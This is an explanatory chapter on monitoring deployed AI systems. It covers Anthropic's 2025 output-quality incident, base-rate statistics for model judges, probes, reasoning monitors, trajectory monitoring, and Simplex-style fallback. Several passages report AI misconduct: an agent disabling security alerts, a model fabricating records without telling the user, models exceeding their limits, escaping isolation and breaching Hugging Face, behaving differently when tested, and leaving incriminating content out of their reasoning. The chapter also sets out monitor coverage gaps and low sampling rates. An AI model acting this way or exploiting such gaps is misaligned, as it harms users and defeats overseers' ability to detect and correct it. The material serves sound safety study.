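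Starting on 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs, where the answers were worse. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of being affected. The errors were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky" and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. As a result, some users got a long series of worse answers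 while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers then occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that should almost never appear. The answer to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

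The remaining fault was in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable pieces of text, which occasionally returned completely wrong results in some configurations. A workaround for a different fault had been hiding it. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024, after finding that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next piece of text. In late August 2025, they deployed new code that they believed fixed the cause of that problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method.

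This fault was hard to reproduce because it could depend on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported problems that fitted the pattern. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back its code too as a precaution. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

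Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, lists it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing error began.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers test samples by hand, and released new versions to a small group first. According to Anthropic, the evaluations did not capture what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A coding benchmark, for instance, may record only that the final program works, even if the model made a mistake along the way. The results were also noisy, which made a small decline hard to distinguish from chance.

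An average over all requests would also have been a poor way to detect the routing error in its early weeks. Even if every misrouted request had failed completely, a model with 95% accuracy would have dropped only to 94.2%. Neither the window rule nor the CUSUM described above would reliably detect such a fall. Separate scores for each group of servers would have had a better chance, because the error affected every short request on the wrong servers. But splitting the data means that each score is based on fewer cases and more scores can give a false alarm.

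Some simple checks on the output would have helped, but comparing live inputs with training inputs would not, because the faults were in how the servers handled requests. For example, an English question rarely calls for an answer with Thai characters, so a program can count such answers without needing the correct answer. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

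Users noticed the problem before it appeared in Anthropic's own measurements. They began reporting worse answers in early August, but the reports at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late August. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic, which seemed routine. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples to reproduce a fault.

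In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken installations of the same model. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, where a routing error would also affect the test requests. The company planned better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep sending reports.

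## Monitoring behaviour

Anthropic's engineers could compare a faulty server with a working one. A company that suspects its chatbot of flattering people has no correct version to compare it with, and careful readers of the same conversations may disagree about whether it is flattering.

### What makes behaviour hard to measure

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent also disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. The log is not enough to determine whether this was misconduct or a misreading of a vague instruction.

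Without ground truth, companies look for indirect evidence. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user ambiguously asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the macro deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user complained that all the data had gone. This method will find little flattery, because flattery seldom makes users unhappy.

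Monitoring is also difficult because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a question gets a harmful answer about once in 1,000 times. A tester who asks it ten times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if users ask it 5,000 times a day, the service will give about five harmful answers daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that many harmful outputs are rare for a model that seems safe but likely to occur at the scale of a deployed service.

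Some users also look for weaknesses deliberately. When the system refuses a request, they rephrase it, and they tell others what worked. A new building can spoil a beam model's predictions, but it isn't designed to do so. A low rate of misbehaviour last month is therefore weaker evidence about next month than a low error rate would be for the beam model.

A model may act differently when it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research with OpenAI, 2025) tested a training method meant to stop models from covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The method significantly reduced this behaviour, but the models' growing ability to recognise the tests made the results harder to interpret.

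OpenAI recently studied models that often reason about the test itself, which it calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is checking. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so a test may rank two models correctly even if it gives the wrong rate of respecting warnings for both.

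Monitoring real use avoids most of this problem, but the monitor has to find a few bad conversations among a great many harmless ones.

### One conversation in ten thousand

Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The company has a model judge, a language model that reads conversations and flags bad ones. It detects 90% of the misbehaviour and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, the judge would produce these results on average:

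| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No misbehaviour | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags across almost a million harmless conversations, and there are only 100 bad ones to detect. If the company reported the flag rate as the rate of misbehaviour, it would overstate that rate about elevenfold.

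The judge undercounts misbehaviour when it is common, because missed cases then outnumber false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) plots this shift from overcounting to undercounting for judges with different error rates. For the judge in this example, the two kinds of error cancel out when about 1% of conversations are bad.

A company that knows both error rates can correct for them. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

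$$\text{flag rate} = d\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flag rate} - f}{d - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for language-model judges. In the example, the flag rate is 0.10899%, so the estimate is (0.0010899 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

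The correction depends so heavily on the false-alarm rate that an error of 0.01 percentage points can hide the problem or double its estimated frequency. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.10% but the company uses 0.11%, the numerator becomes 0.0010899 − 0.0011, and the estimate is about −0.1 in 10,000, which is impossible. If it uses 0.09%, the estimate is about 2.1 in 10,000, roughly twice the true value.

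### How well a company can know its judge

To measure the two error rates, people label a calibration set of conversations and compare their labels with the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how much uncertainty remains in the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{d-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m_1}}$$

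where $p$ is the flag rate among $n$ conversations, and people have labelled $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ bad conversations for calibration.

If the judge reads a million conversations and people label 100,000 harmless ones and 100 bad ones, the standard error is about 1.2 in 10,000, which is larger than the true rate of 1 in 10,000. About 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about false alarms. Lee and colleagues propose dividing the labelling effort according to which errors contribute most to the variance, and here nearly all of it should go to harmless conversations.

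Far fewer labels are needed when the outcome is common. In one example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and about 200 labelled answers give a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a set of about this size to check how well GPT-5.4 could tell whether two comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of the 94 other pairs as similar. That is a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 9%. This may be acceptable for a common outcome, but it would be useless for finding something that happens once in 10,000 times.

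The calibration set also has to resemble real traffic, although it can contain a much larger share of bad conversations because the formula uses the two error rates separately. If the bad examples are unusually obvious, the measured detection rate will be too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* therefore recommends drawing the calibration set by the same sampling method as the conversations the judge will measure.

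A new version of the chatbot can also invalidate the calibration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a judge's measured error rates for another model assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both. Suppose the new version writes longer answers, which raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 0.100% to 0.109%. The judge would then flag about 1,180 conversations per million, the same number as if misbehaviour had doubled.

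A company can avoid the false-alarm problem by having people read every flagged conversation. In the example, they would read 1,090 conversations, confirm 90, and divide that by the detection rate of 0.9 to get 100 real cases per million. At five minutes per conversation, this takes about 91 hours, or roughly an hour for each confirmed case.

Companies would still need to know the judge's detection rate, which is harder to measure because only about one in 100,000 unflagged conversations contains misbehaviour. They can instead test the judge on past incidents or invented examples, but new kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to recognise than either.

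### How many clean conversations are enough

If a tester finds no misbehaviour in $n$ trials, the true rate could still be above zero. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that all $n$ trials are clean is $0.9999^n$. This falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials, so a tester needs about that many clean trials to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. For other small rates $p$, the number of clean trials needed is about $3/p$.

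A service with a million conversations a day could stay just under the limit and still produce almost 100 bad conversations daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the judge detects every bad conversation. If the judge detects 90% of them, the number of trials required rises to about 33,000, and if it detects 20%, to 150,000.

Researchers can reduce the number of trials by making the rare event more common. *Estimating Tail Risks* does this with an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs more often. Each harmful output then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor usually can't use it, and it still relies on a judge to recognise the harmful outputs.

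*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) compares a similar approach with plain sampling. In one test, the event was a model's text containing certain words in a certain order, which had a probability of 1.03 in 10,000. Plain sampling needed 28,999 samples and the new method needed 256, but each of the 256 took so much more computation that plain sampling used less overall. For a rarer event, with a probability of 1.25 in a million, the new method used computation about 35 times as efficiently as plain sampling.

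OpenAI also uses other models to search for misbehaviour that may be too rare to appear in ordinary traffic. These auditing agents change a task, observe what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. For example, they found a model that invented records to replace lost data without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because the auditors choose situations that make it more likely.

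### Safety classifiers and probes

Companies monitor the behaviour of deployed systems with several tools. They usually run the cheapest on everything and the most expensive only on what looks suspicious. Safety classifiers flag restricted content in requests, answers or both. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model calculates internally while it processes text. The model calculates these anyway, so a probe adds little computation.

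According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes. Anthropic's probes read all the layers of the model and classify the request and answer together, to detect help with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and classify only the request, to detect misuse in cyberattacks. The review describes the trade-off between cost and robustness as strong, but reports that in Google DeepMind's work, known ways of tricking the model still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method. That figure comes from deliberate attacks, so it can't be used as the miss rate for ordinary users.

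Both systems look for people misusing a model, but OpenAI also uses probes to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, starting with activation probes, and then a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, which causes more false alarms. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag.

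OpenAI can use the random sample to estimate how many cases the probes miss. If the next layer finds three real cases in the 5% sample, the probes have probably missed about 60 in total. The estimate is rough when misses are rare. If the probes miss 10 cases, there is a 60% chance the sample contains none of them.

### Model judges

A model judge reads the conversation and can follow an argument or detect a contradiction between two answers. The second layer of OpenAI's system is a judge that checks an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

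The models used as judges are getting better. Sheahan compared the judgments of three OpenAI models with human experts' labels on a mix of real conversations and conversations in which people had deliberately provoked misbehaviour. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, and o3 did better than o1, both at detecting real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity from 0 to 7. Letting a judge reason for longer also helped, but less. Misbehaviour was far more common in this set than in normal traffic, so a judge that raises few false alarms on it could still raise many in service.

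A judge can also do badly on a task that seems well suited to it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges monitoring agents that handled transactions over several turns of conversation detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one part of the study, the judge reported no failures at all. The correction formula can't help there, because when there are no false alarms, a flag rate of zero gives an estimated failure rate of zero, however many failures the judge missed.

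Even when such a judge flags some cases, the true rate may be much higher than the flag rate. The paper estimates that if the judge flags one case in ten, the true share could be between 29% and 56%. It presents this as a rough illustration, because the detection rate was measured on patterns of failure, while the flag rate applies to individual turns.

### Monitors that read reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads these steps may detect a plan to deceive the user before the model carries it out, or help explain why the model took an ambiguous action. Processing this extra text takes more compute than reading only the final answer.

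Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is going to do. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on a study that tested whether models could shape their reasoning when told to, for example by not using the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. More than 13 models attempted tasks from a set of over 14,000. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. When the instruction applied to their final output instead, the same models succeeded between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

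OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in controlling its reasoning 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. In the study, telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their success rate by up to four percentage points. These results are encouraging, but a model's ability to control its reasoning is only indirectly related to how much misbehaviour a monitor would catch, because a model can also hide misbehaviour by leaving the important part out of its reasoning.

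Newer models can be harder to monitor. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, for example, was less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI understates how much monitorability has been lost. The post quotes OpenAI's view that the main protection in large-scale customer use is the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. OpenAI regards monitoring mainly as a way to see misbehaviour. Developers could also make reasoning less informative if they train a model on a monitor's output when updating it.

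### Monitoring the whole trajectory

An agent's actions may each look acceptable but together lead to something its user would not have approved. Deleting a file is normal, and so is deleting a backup, but an agent that deletes every copy of a customer's records has caused a serious loss. Trajectory-level monitoring therefore evaluates the whole sequence of actions. This takes more computation than checking each action separately, because the sequence may extend over days and the monitor has to reread or summarise earlier steps to assess the latest one.

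OpenAI introduced this kind of monitoring after problems with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model sometimes exceeded its limits in order to finish a task. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one kept trying. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured these failures, so the company paused access to the model.

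It then built new tests from the incidents and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor reads the entire trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users also received better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

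OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The company then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI's account supports limited, monitored use as a way to find failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for the new monitor's accuracy, because OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The company also tested the monitor on the kinds of incident that had prompted it to build the monitor, so the results may not carry over to other kinds. Weeks without a serious incident are reassuring, but readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate without the number of sessions.

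*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the decision to take a useful model out of service and disclose why. It warned that this approach works only if the company uses the incidents to find the underlying problem. Patching each failure as it appears would leave the cause in place, and the next failure might be worse.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI used its expanded monitoring system to replay the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. In a real case in September, the monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training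 had reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

### Traffic that no monitor reads

The Hugging Face incident began during cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors were not active. A monitor's detection rate applies only to the traffic it covers. If it detects 90% of cases in that traffic but covers 80% of all traffic, it detects 72% of cases overall, or less if misbehaviour is more common in the traffic it doesn't cover.

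Outside reviewers have found gaps of this kind. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the earlier version of OpenAI's system. They found that about 10% of the Codex coding agent traffic that should have been monitored might have gone unreviewed between May and July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this.

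When a safeguard blocks an agent's action, nobody learns what the agent would have done next. OpenAI also warns that its internal traffic reflects how its own researchers work, so the rates it finds there may not apply to customers.

### Human review

People read a small share of the traffic, usually the cases that automated monitors have flagged. They may have evidence that a model judge lacks, and they can ask the user what an instruction meant. Researchers commonly treat their decisions as correct. Lee and colleagues do too, and leave cases where people disagree to future work. The accuracy figures for model judges therefore measure agreement with people, and a judge that is right where its human labeller was wrong is marked wrong.

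Automated investigation can reduce the number of cases people have to read. In OpenAI's system, a third layer reconstructs what happened. It can read an agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, a fourth layer checks the transcript against network records before alerting a person.

In the earlier example, suppose an investigator of this kind confirms 90% of the real flags and dismisses 95% of the false ones. People would then receive 81 real cases and 50 false ones, so 62% of their cases would be real instead of 8%. But the share of misbehaviour that reaches them would fall from 90% to 81%.

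Human reviewers also take time, and they may not be at work when an alert arrives. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's alerts, except those from frontier training, reach staff only during office hours, and that alerts for internal Codex traffic are turned off. It describes human review at Anthropic as slow. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

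### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead of the company's expanded monitoring system at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though this varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* and other press accounts reported the overhead in August 2026.

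Monitoring would add about $20 for every $100 of computing that monitored models use for inference, which is not the same as a fifth of OpenAI's total computing. At the time, OpenAI required monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in evaluations or in training by trial and feedback. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson connected the cost with internal research, so the figure may not apply to a service for customers.

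Monitoring in layers, with probes selecting most of what a model judge reads, takes less computing than having the judge read everything. Suppose the judge uses half as much computing as the work it reads. Reading everything would add 50%. If probes flag 10% of the activity and the judge also reads a random 5% of the rest, it reads 14.5% of the total and adds about 7%, plus the computing for the probes. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic straight to the judge, without using probes first.

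A company can also save money by reviewing only a random sample. Anthropic reviews its internal traffic after the fact, using monitor models weaker than the ones they check, and for part of that traffic it samples only 0.2%. At that rate, even an incident spread over 100 transcripts has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. According to Diario TI, this lightly sampled traffic included the incidents in which Claude models entered real systems without authorisation during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

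## Fallback to a trusted procedure

An alarm helps only if the system can switch to something else. Some systems have an alternative that engineers already trust. For example, a phone can measure every beam, an aircraft can use an older control program, and a self-driving car can stop. These alternatives are usually slower or less capable than the AI, so designers must decide how much evidence of a fault justifies using them.

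### Returning to the ordinary beam sweep

In the beam example, the base station orders the fallback and the phone goes back to measuring all 64 beams. The base station can deactivate the AI function or release its configuration. Under 3GPP's rules, the phone keeps the configuration of a deactivated function, so the base station can reactivate the function more quickly, without resending the configuration. Deactivation suits a temporary disturbance, while release makes more sense if the operator has re-aimed its antennas and the phone has no model for the new arrangement.

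Huang and colleagues treat fallback as a temporary measure. If poor performance persists, the controller near the radio can report it to the slower management loop. Without that report, the phone might stay on the full sweep for months. Calls and data would still work, so the extra measurements and battery use might be the only signs of a problem.

The sweep is a good fallback because it doesn't depend on training data, so a new building can't make it out of date. But it uses the same antenna and receiver as the model, so if a faulty receiver distorts the readings, the sweep may choose the wrong beam too.

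### When falling back is worth it

Suppose the AI does better than the fallback by an amount $G$ in each interval while it is healthy, and worse by an amount $L$ while it is degraded. If the probability of degradation is $p$, the expected advantage of keeping the AI for one more interval is

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L$$

The system should fall back when this is negative, which happens when

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

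With $G = 1$ and $L = 9$, the threshold is 10%. At that threshold, nine out of ten fallbacks would be unnecessary, but the one necessary fallback would gain as much as the other nine lose in total. With $G = L$, the threshold is 50%. If even the degraded AI does better than the fallback, $L$ is negative and the system should keep the AI. The beam model may come close to this case, because a wrong beam often reduces speed only a little, while the full sweep takes four times as many measurements.

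The system can estimate $p$ from its checks. Suppose the beam model's hit rate is 85% when healthy and 50% when degraded, and the initial chance of degradation is 1%. A miss is 0.50/0.15 = 3.3 times as likely from a degraded model, so each miss multiplies the odds of degradation by 3.3, while each hit multiplies them by 0.50/0.85 = 0.59. Two misses in a row raise the probability from 1% to 10.1%, just enough to justify fallback if $L$ is nine times $G$. If $L$ equals $G$, fallback requires four misses in a row, which raise the probability to 55%.

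The result depends heavily on the prior probability of degradation. If that were only 0.1%, two misses would raise the probability to 1.1%. $G$ and $L$ may also be hard to measure in the same units, for example when the AI saves minutes but occasionally injures someone.

### Why returning needs stronger evidence

If a system left the AI above 10% and returned to it below 10%, small changes in the estimate could make it switch back and forth. Each switch has a cost, such as extra messages or an interruption in service. Call this cost $C$, and suppose the system expects to keep its choice for $n$ intervals. Leaving the AI is then worthwhile only if the expected saving over those intervals exceeds $C$, and the same applies to returning. This gives two thresholds:

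$$\text{leave if } p > \frac{G + C/n}{G+L}, \qquad \text{return if } p < \frac{G - C/n}{G+L}$$

With $G = 1$, $L = 9$, $C = 5$ and $n = 10$, the system switches from the AI to the trusted procedure above 15% and switches back below 5%. Between these values it keeps using whichever one it is already using. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis, and a thermostat uses one to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

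A degraded model can also pass a test by luck. While the phone makes full sweeps, it can keep running the inactive model and compare each prediction with the measured best beam. If it predicts ten times a second, 20 comparisons take two seconds. Suppose the operator stops the model when it gets fewer than 12 hits in 20 and lets it return at 12 or more. A model that is right half the time would then pass 25% of the time. Requiring 16 hits cuts this to 0.6%, while a healthy model with an 85% hit rate would still pass 83% of the time.

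Even a 0.6% pass rate is too high if a bad model can try again every two seconds, because it would get back into service after about six minutes on average. The operator could require several passes in a row or make the model wait longer after each failure.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The switching rule weighs average gains against average losses, which is a poor basis for a decision when waiting one more second could make a crash unavoidable. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, instead switches to a simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

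In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the underlying idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast, complicated one. They run the fast program but allow it only to rearrange items, not to add, delete or alter them. A simple check then tests whether the output is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The final result is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

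A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Simplex checks only where the command would take the vehicle. If the simple controller could still recover from there, Simplex allows the command.

A Simplex system has an advanced controller that normally runs the system, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all the safety limits, from recoverable states, where the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car moving at 50 km/h towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time.

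Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose simple controller only brakes. At speed $v$ and with maximum deceleration $a$, its braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the rover moves at 3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 2.25 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, it also has to allow for what the AI might do before the next check. If the AI accelerates at 2 m/s², the rover covers 0.31 metres in that time, reaches 3.2 m/s, and then needs 2.56 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch if the nearest obstacle is less than 2.87 metres away.

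Other systems need more complicated calculations. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, Foo explains that engineers can often calculate an ellipsoid of states that the system, once inside, never leaves under the simple controller. They find the largest ellipsoid that fits within the safety limits and switch to the simple controller when the system reaches its edge. Some chemical processes have no model precise enough for this, so engineers may have to find the boundary by experiment.

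### Why the backup should be simple

Engineers could instead write several complex programs and let them vote. Sha argued against this with a model in which the probability that a program works is

$$R = e^{-C/E}$$

where $C$ now stands for the program's complexity and $E$ for the effort spent on developing it. Take $C = 1$ and $E = 10$ as illustrative values. One program then works with a probability of 90.5%. If three teams each get a third of the effort and their programs decide by majority vote, the figure falls to 83.3%, because each program is less reliable. If half the effort instead goes into a backup that is one tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of the two programs works is 99.6%.

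The last figure assumes that failures are independent and that a perfect check detects bad output. Foo notes that Sha considered such assumptions hard to meet in practice. The formula is also only a simple curve that fits some plausible assumptions, such as that more complex software has more bugs. It supports using a simple backup in principle but can't predict a real system's reliability.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Engineers had more than 25 years of experience with those laws. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

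A backup can be simpler still. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The manoeuvre can't complete the flight's mission, but it only has to get the aircraft out of danger.

Some tasks may need a more capable backup that engineers can't verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use checks while the system runs instead of verifying the backup beforehand. They prove that their design is safe, and in one case study it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though its neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

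### Returning control under Simplex

According to Phan and colleagues, the simple controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Their decision module can return control to the AI. It either simulates the AI for a number of steps and returns control only if no new switch would follow, or waits until the system is far enough from the switching boundary. The choice of steps or distance made little difference in their experiments. A poor choice would not make the system unsafe, because the decision module would still take control back from the AI in time.

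An unchanged AI may fail again in the same situation, so Phan and colleagues also retrain it while the simple controller is in charge. They compared two training methods on a system that balances a pendulum. One replaced the AI's unrecoverable actions with those of the simple controller and trained the AI on the replacements. The other kept the unrecoverable actions as training examples and penalised them. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the AIs trained on replacements took an unrecoverable action in every run, while the AIs trained with penalties took none. Good examples from the fallback may therefore not be enough to teach an AI what to avoid.

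### What the safety check can't detect

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. The AI can propose any action, but it controls the vehicle only while a monitor confirms that the safety conditions hold. The system may also reject or modify a single action without replacing the AI, for example by capping the speed. In more serious cases, a drone might hover and a car might brake.

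A strong objection to this approach is that the monitor often depends on AI too. If the system that interprets the camera images misses a pedestrian, the braking calculation uses the distance to the next obstacle the system did detect. The car can then hit the pedestrian even if the calculation is formally correct. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and want perception systems to report their uncertainty so that the monitor can restrict the AI earlier. But they warn that a threshold calibrated in tests does not guarantee safety.

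Simplex is still useful because a braking controller is easier to verify than a whole driving system. Its guarantee covers most of what matters for a robot that measures its position and speed reliably, but for a car in city traffic it leaves out one of the hardest parts, detecting what is on the road.

### When a car stops

J3016, an engineering standard from SAE International, defines levels of driving automation. It uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the usual end point of a fallback. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 3 car alerts a person to take over, while a Level 4 car has to reach the minimal risk condition without a person's help.

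A robotaxi that detects a fault would typically choose a place to stop, drive there if it can, turn on its hazard lights and contact the company. Pulling over avoids blocking traffic, but the faulty system has to drive a little longer than if it stopped in the lane.

Pulling over can itself cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull out of traffic. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit after the accident, and the company eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

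Stopping in the road caused much wider trouble on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed, and cars stood at intersections with hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

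GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 robotaxi stops of two minutes or more. People had to move about 60 of the cars manually, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures are second-hand. A car waiting for an answer may not have formally reached a minimal risk condition, but it still blocked the road.

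A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. According to Cyprus Mail, Waymo set up its confirmation procedure during early deployment, when no single cause could have stopped so many cars at once.

In the switching rule, suppose $G = 1$ and $L = 9$ when one car stops on an otherwise clear street. If gridlock makes stopping worse by 3 units, continuing becomes 3 units better by comparison, so $G$ rises to 4, $L$ falls to 6, and the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. A threshold that is right for one car can therefore be wrong for a fleet, although a car that can't tell whether the junction is clear should still wait.

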